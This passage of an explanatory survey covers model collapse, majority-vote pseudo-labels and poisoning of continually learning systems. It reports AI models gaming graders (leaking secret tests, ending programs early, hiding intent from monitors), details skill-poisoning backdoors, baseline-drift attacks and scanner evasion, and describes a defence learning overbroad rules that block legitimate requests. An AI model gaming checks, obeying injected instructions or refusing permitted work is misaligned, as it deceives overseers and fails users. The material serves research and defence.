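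The dispute is now mainly about mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result, called strong model collapse, that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. The apparent conflict with Gerstgrasser and colleagues comes from different standards. They asked whether the error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data, so a model with a stable error could still count as collapsed.

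The remedies are also hard to apply to the web. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that they assume a developer who controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels. Someone who downloads new web pages may have none of these. Old archives still provide plenty of human text, but none about anything that has happened since.

### Mistakes that become labels

Methods such as R-Zero train a model on its own most common answer to each question, so when that answer is wrong, the model trains on a wrong label. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, and it wins the next majority vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

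*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Almost all of the problems were too hard for the model, so nearly every pseudo-label was wrong. During training, the model's answers came to agree almost completely with each other, while its accuracy fell to zero.

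A model can also increase its reward without reasoning, by giving the same answer to everything. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training on majority votes often improved models at first, then sharply degraded them as the models began giving the same final answer to entire batches of questions. The team's remedy still rewards agreement, but it excludes the final answer's tokens from training so that only the reasoning is adjusted. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 29.5 to 43.3, close to the 43.9 from training on true answers. Ordinary majority voting reached 41.4, but only because the team used true answers to pick the best version of the model from before the collapse.

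Despite these failures, voting often works surprisingly well. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the gradients from many questions, and less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question's own gradient. If the errors from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, quadrupling the number of questions only doubles the combined size of the errors, while the useful signal roughly quadruples once the batch is large enough. In one batch of 256 questions, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of those they analysed, but they estimate that the update still made right answers more likely on 82 per cent of the 76.

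On this account, the effect of errors depends on whether they have something in common. When Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30 per cent of correct grades at random, the direction of the update stayed the same. Reversing the same share by a rule that picked the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones destroyed that direction. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, or when a model trains on the same questions until the errors accumulate. The second may have happened with the competition problems, since there were only 30 of them. Even in the favourable cases, training on true answers gave better final results.

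Self-play makes the problem harder because the questions change too. Wei and colleagues, who compared several self-play methods on mathematics, also ran their own method for seven rounds without its memory of past mistakes. The average score peaked at 69.5 per cent in round 3 and fell to 68.0 by round 7. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 83 per cent in round 1 to 65 per cent in round 5. Adding the memory and a stricter filter raised the round 5 accuracy to 75 per cent, but the full method's benchmark score still fell from 72.3 per cent in round 5 to 71.4 in round 7. The team chose which round's model to keep by testing on 600 questions with known answers.

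A model's labels can become less accurate without the model getting worse. *AERO* (2026) reports that only 35 per cent of majority answers were correct by the fifth round of its experiment, and attributes the decline to harder questions. The falling benchmark scores are better evidence that a model is getting worse.

Other systems do not decline so soon. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model that answers questions about images was still improving in round 5. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) found that pseudo-labels became more accurate over three rounds, during which one model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6. But when Yu and colleagues continued with the same settings, further rounds brought little or no benefit and sometimes lowered scores.

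Training for less time between rounds can help. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), when a system that marked emphasis in speech trained for 50 epochs before relabelling its data, its label-quality score fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Training for ten epochs gave the most consistent results. Such precautions limit the damage, but as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

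### Tasks that become narrower

A model that writes its own tasks tends to write familiar ones. Yu and colleagues warn that it samples from patterns to which it already assigns high probability and neglects rare but demanding ones, such as subtle metaphors. The solver then passes most of the tasks but learns little from them, and the problem may not show up in benchmark scores straight away.

Tasks can also look harder without requiring anything new. Wei and colleagues give an example in which unguided self-play made a question longer by adding a story but no new mathematical condition. If the proposer gets the most reward when the solver succeeds half the time, it can also lower the solver's success rate by writing contradictory or vague tasks instead of harder ones. In their study of skill libraries, Huang and colleagues therefore give no reward for tasks that fail validity checks. In the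 same study, self-play without the library could not produce any valid logic puzzles.

Validity checks remove bad tasks but don't make the remaining ones more varied. To add variety, one method reserves part of each round for tasks written without any skill as a guide, and turns new kinds of task into new skills. Other methods get variety from outside documents or human examples.

### Fooling the grader

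Even a program that checks answers may have a bug, and a model can get credit by exploiting it. For instance, a coding model might find the file with the expected answers and copy them instead of solving the problem.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, found so much of this behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not measure the model's ability reliably. METR estimates a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated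 such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR considers none of these figures robust. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools, though it adds that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

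This is evidence that a model exploited graders, but it does not show what in the model's training caused this, because METR tested the finished model and did not compare versions with different training. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, gives more direct evidence. It describes a model that learned during reinforcement learning to pass coding tasks by ending the program before all the tests had run. This trick spread across the model's training tasks until the team fixed the environment.

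Reinforcement learning can spread such a trick quickly because a false pass earns the same reward as a real one. Suppose a model solves a very hard problem in one attempt in 100,000 but fools the grader in one in 10,000. Then ten of every eleven passing attempts are false, and training mostly reinforces the trick. A grader that is wrong once in 10,000 attempts would seem very reliable on easy problems, where most passes are real.

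Developers can fix known bugs, keep tests where the model can't reach them, and have people or other models inspect successful attempts. If the grader is a language model, its biases are another weakness. When Yu and colleagues tested such graders on answers with misleading length, formatting or tone, the best grader preferred the worse answer in 16 per cent of comparisons, even with a written scoring guide.

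Punishing visible signs of cheating can backfire. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it kept cheating but learned to hide its intentions. METR commends OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, and adds that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may only have learned to evade detection.

### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

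Networks store different skills in the same weights, so learning one can damage another. If a spam filter trains on mail in which most invoices are fraudulent, the weight for "invoice" rises, and the filter may start blocking real invoices it used to accept. Researchers call severe cases "catastrophic forgetting."

Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained one network on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell photographs of two things apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. The network reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did little better than a simple linear network, and at some step sizes it did worse.

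The team saw the same thing when a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk. The ground's friction never changed, yet the robot improved for about 3 million training steps and then deteriorated. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt. Most units in its network had become inactive, so they no longer contributed to learning.

Dohare and colleagues largely prevented this with continual backpropagation, the method Sutton hopes to build on at Oak Lab. At each step, it resets a tiny share of units, chosen from those the network uses least. Weight decay also helped, but some popular training methods, including the Adam optimiser, made the problem worse. The team lacked the resources to repeat such long experiments with large language models, so it is uncertain how severe the loss would be in them.

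In SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, a language model reads a passage, writes statements that follow from it, and is fine-tuned on them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the kinds of statement that lead to better answers. When the model answered questions about a passage it could no longer see, this training raised its accuracy from 32.7 per cent to 47.0 per cent. Training on the passage alone raised it only to 33.5 per cent. But as the model learned one passage after another, it began to forget earlier ones, and its accuracy on them declined. SEAL also needed questions with known answers to compute its rewards.

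Learning from its own output can help a model remember its earlier training. *RL's Razor* (Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation for the same gain on a new task. Forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to change them less.

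Shenfeld and colleagues used this idea in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). One copy of the model is given an expert's demonstration. A second copy makes its own attempts without the demonstration and learns to match the first copy. In their tests, one model learned several skills in succession without losing the earlier ones. The result is encouraging, but the tests covered only a few skills, not years of use, and the demonstrations came from outside the model.

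Song, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models*, largely avoid the problem by making each change temporary. For every question, their model writes five similar problems with solutions and briefly trains a small set of extra weights on them, while the original weights stay frozen. This method raised average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks by 6.4 points. Because every question starts from the same frozen model, training should cause no lasting forgetting, but the model also doesn't retain what it learns.

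### What a reliable outside check can fix

A reliable check removes false pseudo-labels wherever it applies. If Python computes the answer to a problem, a wrong answer fails the check no matter how many of the model's attempts agree on it. A developer can use even a few hundred questions with known answers to decide when to stop a run, as Wei and colleagues did. Exploitation of the check is harder to rule out, because training favors attempts that pass it, and the check has to stay reliable on those attempts.

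Checking answers doesn't restore lost variety, and may speed up the loss. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's practice problems are of a rare kind, and it solves 30 per cent of those but 90 per cent of the others. If it trains only on correct solutions, the rare kind makes up 3.6 per cent of its new training data. To keep rare cases, the developer has to retain original data, add examples from outside, or give rare cases more weight.

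Developers can easily detect forgetting if they keep tests of old skills, and they can then return to an earlier version or mix old examples into the training. But checking a network's answers does not restore its ability to learn. The simulated robot lost the ability to walk even though it had an accurate measure of its movement in every attempt.

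## How can an attacker mislead a system that keeps learning after deployment?

A system that keeps learning after deployment trains on whatever it meets in use, and some of that may come from an attacker. The security company MixMode has argued that constant learning makes a system safer. *Why Training Matters* (Wiens, 2020) presents this argument in an extract from a MixMode white paper by Peter Stephenson, a cybersecurity specialist. Stephenson describes an attacker who sends test events to a detector, notes which ones it flags, and uses the results to build a copy. The attacker then adjusts a malicious event until the copy classifies it as harmless. Stephenson argues that this works against a detector with a fixed training set. He concludes that "there can be no misclassification" by a detector that learns continuously from its surroundings, because it has no such set.

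An attacker's copy of a system goes out of date when the system changes, but the attacker can probe the system again. Constant learning doesn't make every classification correct. If an intruder is already active when a detector starts observing a network, the detector will learn the intruder's traffic as normal. The attacker can also supply some of the observations that the detector learns from.

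### A moving baseline

Suppose a monitor tracks how many megabytes a computer sends out each minute. It keeps a baseline b, its estimate of normal traffic, and moves the baseline a fraction a of the way towards each new reading x:

$$b \leftarrow b + a(x - b)$$

A simple monitoring system might measure x, the megabytes of data sent out each minute, and raise an alarm if x is more than t above a baseline b. After each reading, it moves b toward x by a fraction a of the difference. If a is 0.01 and t is 10, an attacker who controls every reading can keep each one just under the alarm limit, b + t, which raises the baseline by almost a × t = 0.1 each time. After 1,000 readings, or about 17 hours, the baseline has risen by almost 100. If it started at 50, the alarm limit has risen from 60 to almost 160, and the attacker can copy out 150 megabytes a minute without raising an alarm.

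An attacker who supplies only some of the readings can do much less. Let v be the attacker's share, and let the other readings average m. The attacker's readings pull the baseline up by at most t each, and the ordinary ones pull it back by b − m on average. The two balance when vt = (1 − v)(b − m), so the largest average shift is about

$$b - m = \frac{vt}{1 - v}$$

With v = 0.2 this limit is 2.5, however long the attacker continues. It rises to 10 if the attacker controls half the readings, and to 90 if the attacker controls 90 per cent. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov derived a bound of this form for a similar detector in 2010. Slower learning makes the attack take longer, but it doesn't change the limit, because a does not appear in the formula.

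The limit holds only if the monitor keeps learning from ordinary readings. Suppose it discarded any reading more than 10 away from the baseline as an outlier. An attacker who supplied over half the readings could then push the baseline more than 10 above normal traffic. From that point, the monitor would discard the ordinary readings and learn only from the attacker's.

### Filters, monitors and Tay

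Researchers demonstrated attacks of this kind long before language models. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that people retrain on their own mail. By controlling 1 per cent of the training messages, they made the filter block so much legitimate mail that it became useless. The attack messages were correctly labelled as spam, but they contained ordinary words that the filter learned to treat as signs of spam.

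The team also proposed a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message, and rejects the message if including it lowers accuracy. This worked well against the general attack but not against an attack meant to block one particular future email, because the emails used to measure accuracy did not resemble the targeted one.

A year later, Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues tested a monitor that looks for unusual traffic across a large network and relearns what is normal every week. In simulations based on recorded traffic, an attacker who added slightly more traffic each week made a later flood of traffic much harder to detect. A version of the monitor that gave less weight to extreme readings was much harder to mislead.

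The most famous case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from its conversations and released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. Tay is weaker evidence about learning than people often assume, because it produced some of its worst posts when users told it to repeat their words. Microsoft never published a technical account that separated those posts from anything Tay had learned.

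### Agents that write their own skills

Many newer AI agents learn without changing their weights. After a batch of tasks, a language model reads the records of what the agent did and writes a skill, a set of instructions or a program that the agent loads for similar tasks later. An attacker who influences those records may be able to influence the skill.

Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, gave the attacker no more access than an ordinary user, who can submit tasks and read the answers. The aim was to plant a backdoor with a harmless extra action, such as adding a line to an answer or writing a code into a spreadsheet. The agent learned from 40 runs, half of them with the trigger, and the team then tested it on new tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also completed the task correctly. These are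 the average success rates over three sets of tasks, for two systems that write skills:

| Model | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 66.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 70.6% |

With the Qwen model, writing the rule directly into the skill succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time, so submitting tasks worked almost as well as editing the skill itself. Stronger models were mostly more vulnerable. With SkillOpt, GPT-5.5 correctly completed 71.7 per cent of the tasks containing the trigger, and took the planted action in nearly all of those.

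In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an attacker add 20 tasks, with reference answers, to the 40 or 50 that an agent practises on. The attacker also knew how the agent learned and could test the attack on a similar agent first. Across four learning systems and three sets of tasks, the planted behaviour appeared in an average of 79.6 per cent of trials with the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.1 percentage points. The attack worked about as well when the test agent was built on a different language model. In a more harmful version, the trigger made an agent based on Kimi-K2.5 give wrong answers to 80.0 per cent of the table questions it otherwise answered correctly, compared with 54.1 per cent for an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

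Learning only from successful runs would not prevent such attacks. As *SkillPoison* (2026) points out, a success shows only that an action was valid under the conditions of that task. For example, deleting files without a backup may be fine in a test folder, but a skill that leaves out that condition could destroy someone's work.

Some coding agents also use libraries of skills that strangers contribute to. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, cite an audit that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 in public marketplaces. They planted eight harmful skills in a library of 240 and gave agents 153 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents used planted skills as models when writing new ones, copied the harmful code, and saved the results in the library, so they could cause harm without running a planted skill.

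This happened in 20.3 to 41.8 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, and the copied code nearly always ran. With harmless versions of the same eight skills, the rates were 18 to 32 percentage points lower. The planted skills were written to encourage copying, but one model still copied the harmful code in 11.1 per cent of tasks without that encouragement.

Ordinary tasks do little to remove a rule planted in these agents, because they rarely contain the trigger. The same is true of backdoors planted before deployment, but not of a moving baseline, which ordinary traffic pulls back down. When Luo and colleagues put the trigger in only 5 of the 40 runs, the attack still succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for 20 runs. A single planted skill, 0.4 per cent of the library, led one of Wu and colleagues' agents to write harmful skills in 19.6 per cent of tasks.

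### How long a planted change lasts

The duration of the damage depends largely on where the system stores what it learns.

| What changes | How long the change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A stored memory | until someone deletes it, though it affects only tasks for which the agent retrieves it | delete the record |
| A stored skill or rule | until someone removes it, even if the original record is gone | find and delete the skill and everything copied from it |
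| The weights | until further training happens to reverse it | restore an earlier version and lose later learning, or retrain |

Once the attacker stops, ordinary readings bring a simple baseline back to normal, halving the shift about every 69 readings at a = 0.01. Skills may not recover. The backdoor that Luo and colleagues planted still worked 42.2 to 46.7 per cent of the time after up to five further updates on harmless tasks, with no steady decline.

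Deleting poisoned data doesn't necessarily remove its effect. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed poisoned records among the experience that an agent learns from, then tested the agent on the same 25 tasks under three conditions. The planted behaviour appeared in 17 tasks when the agent had the poisoned records in front of it, in 10 when it had only the skills made from them, and in 8 after the team deleted the records but left the skills in place.

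These are small numbers from one language model, and the agent carried out no harmful actions. A task counted if the agent selected a skill that a pattern search or the same language model flagged as harmful. In a separate test with a mixed library, 305 of 356 skills came from poisoned records, a far higher share than a real attacker could expect.

Copying makes removal harder still. Wu and colleagues withdrew their planted skills after the first round, then replaced half the library in each of five further rounds. They compare the spread of harmful skills to that of a disease. On average, each infected skill leads to

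$$\rho = c \times q \times \varphi$$

new ones per round, where c is the chance that an agent copies the skill after retrieving it, q is how often agents retrieve it, and φ is the share of new skills that survive replacement. If c is 0.5, q is 4 and φ is 0.6, ρ is 1.2 and the infection grows. If agents retrieve the skill only twice, ρ is 0.6 and the infection dies out.

With Qwen3, the infection kept growing without the planted skills, and by the fifth round 68 per cent of tasks produced a new harmful skill. The infection also persisted in two of the other five models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied harmful skills most readily, but its infection collapsed because the skills it wrote were too specific for later tasks to retrieve. The formula wrongly predicted that this infection would survive. Wu and colleagues think similar copies crowded each other out of the search results, an effect the formula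 ignores.

A developer can't undo an attack on a network's weights by deleting a separate entry, and instead needs saved earlier versions of the weights and some idea of when the attack began. A gradual attack may have no obvious starting point.

### Checking what an agent stores

A planted lesson can be harder to recognise after the agent has rewritten it. In the study by Ying and colleagues, a language model flagged 98.5 per cent of the poisoned records but only 11.4 per cent of the skills that one system made from them. Each record produced about four skills, and some of these may not have contained the harmful part, but the gap is still large. In a sample of these skills, the model flagged 36.7 per cent when it saw only their content and 10.0 per cent when it also saw their harmless-looking names and descriptions.

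Wu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in standard tools. Searching for all the planted names caught none of the 275 harmful skills the agents wrote, because the agents had chosen new names. A code scanner caught 85 per cent of them, but only 7 per cent after the team changed one line of the harmful code. A classifier that looks for injected instructions flagged 11 per cent of the harmful skills and 43 per cent of the clean ones.

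The most effective defence in that study was a short instruction in the agent's system prompt not to copy the kind of pattern the attack relied on. It reduced the rate to 6.7 per cent or less with no significant loss in completed tasks. But this defence depends on the model following the instruction, and a different attack might not use that pattern. Wu and colleagues therefore also propose a quarantine that keeps new skills out of later tasks unless they carry an approved signature, though this can be no more reliable than the check someone makes before signing.

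Ying and colleagues tested two defences, a review of each skill before it is stored and a monitor that blocks risky actions as the agent works. In one system, the planted behaviour occurred in 1 of 15 tasks with the review, none with the monitor and 2 with both. Removing some skills had led the agent to choose others whose actions the monitor did not recognise. The sample is too small to rank the defences, since zero in 15 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20 per cent. In a second system, the rate was still 85 per cent with the same monitor. The rate fell to 20 per cent only after the team added patterns based on the attacks the monitor had missed.

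Safety-trained models were not consistently harder to attack. Luo and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often against the safeguard version of the smaller of two open OpenAI models (43.3 per cent, down from 53.9 for the standard version), but more often against the safeguard version of the larger one (51.7 per cent, up from 47.8).

Ying and colleagues also recommend tracking which experience each skill came from, so that deleting a bad record also removes the skills derived from it. They did not test this. It should make clean-up easier, but someone still has to identify the bad record first.

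### A defence that learned too much

An attack can also make a system too cautious. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a defence that reads records of harmful actions and writes rules to prevent similar ones. They tested it in a simulated Slack workspace, where the agent read text containing a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly identified the harm. But SED often wrote a rule that was too broad, treating adding people as dangerous in general rather than only when the request came from untrusted text.

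After this one attack, an agent based on the model Nemotron completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, compared with 50 of 50 without the attack. It still completed every unrelated task. Constant learning had protected the agent against the original attack, which failed in all 60 further attempts, but it had also blocked some legitimate work. Later harmless use raised the success rate on legitimate requests to add or invite people to about 60 to 65 per cent, while the rule remained in memory.

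Noor and Jiang tried two ways to narrow such rules. One gives SED a legitimate example alongside the attack. The other tests each new rule on automatically generated legitimate requests and rewrites it if it blocks them. These are the shares of legitimate requests completed in a separate set of runs, in which the attack did slightly less damage to the first agent:

| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
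|---|---|---|
| Without the attack | 100% | 100% |
| After the attack | 52% | 44% |
| With a legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With tests of each new rule | 88% | 60% |

Neither method weakened protection against the original attack, and neither was better for both models. Even when the rule was correct, the agent still refused in some cases because it applied the rule too cautiously.

The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 did not obey it, so SED had nothing to learn from. More direct attempts to corrupt SED also failed. For example, false reports of harm in the text it read did not fool it in any of 10 cases. However, SED sometimes judged legitimate actions harmful even without an attacker, and could then learn needless restrictions. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

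### Corrupted rewards

Some deployed systems learn from rewards, such as clicks on recommended videos. An attacker can fake these rewards, which is called reward poisoning. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained a network to resist such attacks. The network's weights stay fixed in use, but it chooses each action based on its past actions and rewards, so false rewards can still mislead it.

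In their simplest test, the network chooses among five options with unknown average rewards, 500 times in a row. An attacker can alter the reward after any choice with a probability of 40 per cent. During training, simulated attackers learned to mislead the network while it learned to identify the best option from the corrupted history. The team measured regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option:

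$$\sum_{h=1}^{500} (\mu_{\text{best}} - \mu_h)$$

Here μ_best is the average reward of the best option and μ_h that of the option chosen at step h. A fixed attack alters each option's reward by a set amount, while an adaptive one responds to what the learner has done. Lower figures are better:

| Learner | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained against fixed attacks | 22.8 | 88.1 | 13.8 |
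| Network trained against adaptive attacks | 38.0 | 37.1 | 21.3 |
| Network without such training | 61.6 | 97.9 | 12.1 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 106.3 | 90.2 | 9.1 |
| Older method that ignores extreme rewards | 88.4 | 85.1 | 15.8 |

Training against attacks helped a great deal when the attack was of the expected kind. Against an adaptive attacker, the network trained on fixed attacks did no better than the older method. The network trained on adaptive attacks held up against both kinds, but its regret without an attack was more than twice that of Thompson sampling. The training also requires the best action for every practice task, which a developer can supply for simulated tasks but usually not for the open world. Replacing 30 per cent of those answers with the second-best option raised regret under a fixed attack from 24.2 to 41.2.

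Sometimes the problem itself makes poisoning expensive. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study learners that estimate rewards from shared features. For a single decision, the predicted reward of action a is φ(a)·θ, where φ(a) lists the action's features and θ holds the value of each feature. An attacker who wants the learner to prefer action a† looks for false values θ† that give the largest margin

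$$\varepsilon^* = \max_{\theta^\dagger}\,\min_{a \neq a^\dagger}\,\big(\varphi(a^\dagger) - \varphi(a)\big)\cdot\theta^\dagger \quad\text{with}\quad \varphi(a^\dagger)\cdot\theta^\dagger = \varphi(a^\dagger)\cdot\theta$$

and with a bound on the size of θ†. The condition on the right leaves the reward for a† unaltered, so the attacker pays nothing whenever the learner chooses it. If ε* is positive, the attack is cheap, because the attacker alters rewards only when the learner tries something else, which happens less and less often. If those occasions grew with the square root of the number of rounds, there would be about 1,000 in a million rounds. If ε* is zero or negative, the cost of a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even against some standard learners with no special defence.

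Suppose a video site estimates one number, the value of a minute of viewing, and an attacker wants it to recommend five-minute videos over ten-minute ones. If the attacker leaves the rewards for five-minute videos unaltered, those rewards fix the value of a minute and ten-minute videos look twice as good, so ε* is negative and the attack fails. If the site estimated a separate value for each video, the attacker could make the longer ones look bad. The protection also depends on the attacker's goal, since someone promoting ten-minute videos would not need to alter anything. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in a real environment that the linear model only approximates.

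## Should a system facing adversaries be frozen, retrained or left to learn?

A developer whose model faces adversaries can leave it unchanged, retrain it periodically on newly checked data, or let it learn from the inputs it receives. Retraining on checked data is usually best, because a frozen model goes out of date and a model that learns from unchecked inputs gives attackers a way to change it.

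| | Frozen | Retrained on checked data | Left to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of adaptation | none | days to months, depending on how long labelling and testing take | minutes to hours |
| Openings for attack | inputs designed to fool a model that never changes | the same between versions, plus any planted data that passes the checks | planted inputs, records or rewards at any time |
| Ease of testing | one round of tests covers the whole period of use, though threats may change | the developer can test each version before release | the system in use soon differs from the one the developer tested |
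| Ease of reversal | no later changes to reverse | restore the previous version | find out when the attack began, then restore a saved copy or delete what the system learned |
| Cost | low at first, then rising losses from missed attacks | expert labels, computation and tests for every version | few labels, but constant monitoring and occasional clean-up |

Freezing a model doesn't remove a backdoor planted before deployment. It also gives attackers as long as they like to look for weaknesses, as the team that beat KataGo did. But freezing makes sense if the task hardly changes, as with reading handwritten digits. Constant learning is reasonable if mistakes do little harm and outsiders have little influence on the data, as when a phone keyboard learns its owner's favourite words.

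### What freezing costs a malware detector

According to *Trident* (2026), malware authors often upload early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and change the code until nothing detects it. A detector that is trained only once therefore faces malware that looks less and less like its training data.

For years, published tests hid most of this decline. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, retested two well-known Android detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malware. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall R (the share of malware that the detector flags):

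$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The malware detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the apps were split at random into training and test sets, as in most earlier studies. A random split can put apps from 2016 in the training set and apps from 2014 in the test set, so a detector has often trained on later relatives of the malware it is tested on. When the detectors trained only on apps from 2014 and were tested on apps from the next two years, their average scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. DREBIN's warnings were still right about 75 per cent of the time, but it caught only 48 per cent of the malware.

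Neither detector is a neural network. A neural network using the same features as DREBIN also declined, but it held up somewhat better, averaging 0.64.

Pendlebury and colleagues then retrained the two older detectors every month. In most versions of the experiment they added labels only for the apps on which the detector was least certain, a method called active learning. The last column below divides the number of labels by 80, an estimate of how many samples an average company's analysts can review in a day:

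| New apps labelled over two years | Number of labels | DREBIN | MaMaDroid | Days of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 | 0 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 | 9 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.656 | 90 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 | 225 |
| all | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 | 900 |

For DREBIN, the first 709 labels produced over half the improvement gained from labelling every app, and 7,189 labels produced about 90 per cent of it. Labelling more than a quarter of the apps added almost nothing. Even with every app labelled, DREBIN stayed well below the 0.91 from the random split. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, also warns that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

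Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, found a similar pattern in newer data, from 2017 to 2022. They used two older kinds of classifier, a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM), and set each one to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless programs. The table gives average F1 scores, multiplied by 100, and shows the best method they tried at each level of labelling:

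| Labels added after the start | Windows, random forest | Android, random forest | Android, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.3 | 78.1 | 80.0 |
| the detector's own pseudo-labels | 60.9 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| expert labels for 1% of new programs | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| expert labels for 10% | 90.4 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| expert labels for all | 91.4 | 86.1 | 85.4 |

On Windows, the frozen detector caught 56.6 per cent of malware and the fully retrained one 86.7 per cent. Part of that gap may be artificial, because the Windows data combines two collections whose makers chose samples differently.

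Detectors that trained on their own predicted labels, called pseudo-labels, did worse than detectors that never retrained, because wrong labels reinforced their mistakes. Pseudo-labels did help after the team had retrained the detector on the 1 or 2 per cent of new programs that experts had labelled. This is evidence against training a detector only on its own labels, but not against all constant learning, since a deployed system might also get reliable corrections from outside.

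Retraining with a small number of labels can make a system worse if the developer chooses badly which programs to label. The SVM scored 80.0 without retraining and 78.5 after retraining with labels for 1 per cent of the Android apps, picked at random.

The savings also look less impressive in absolute terms. If the 1.5 million Windows files were spread evenly over two years, 10 per cent of them would be about 6,250 a month, but analysts who review 80 a day can cover only about 2,400 a month. *DRMD* (2025) traces the figure of 80 to a 2016 estimate, so analysts with current tools may be faster. But *CITADEL* (2025) puts the number of new Android malware samples at over 300,000 a month. Even ten times the 2016 rate would cover only about 8 per cent of them.

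Labels also take time to become reliable. According to *CITADEL*, antivirus vendors may need weeks to agree on a new variant. Pendlebury and colleagues left out the newest apps, citing evidence that vendors' verdicts take about a year to settle. A developer who retrains every day therefore has to use labels that may later turn out to be wrong.

Neither experiment included an attacker who planted files in the training data. Active learning might help such an attacker, who could upload thousands of borderline files to use up the analysts' time.

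### How often to retrain

The following model is the author's own illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real system. Suppose a model works perfectly on the day of its release, and every day after that its staleness costs d more than the day before. Each retraining costs c in labels, computation and tests. It also gives an attacker an opportunity to plant data, with an expected loss of r. If the developer retrains every T days, staleness costs dT/2 a day on average, and the average daily cost is

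$$\frac{dT}{2} + \frac{c + r}{T}$$

Longer intervals raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where its slope, d/2 − (c + r)/T², is zero:

$$T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2(c + r)}{d}}$$

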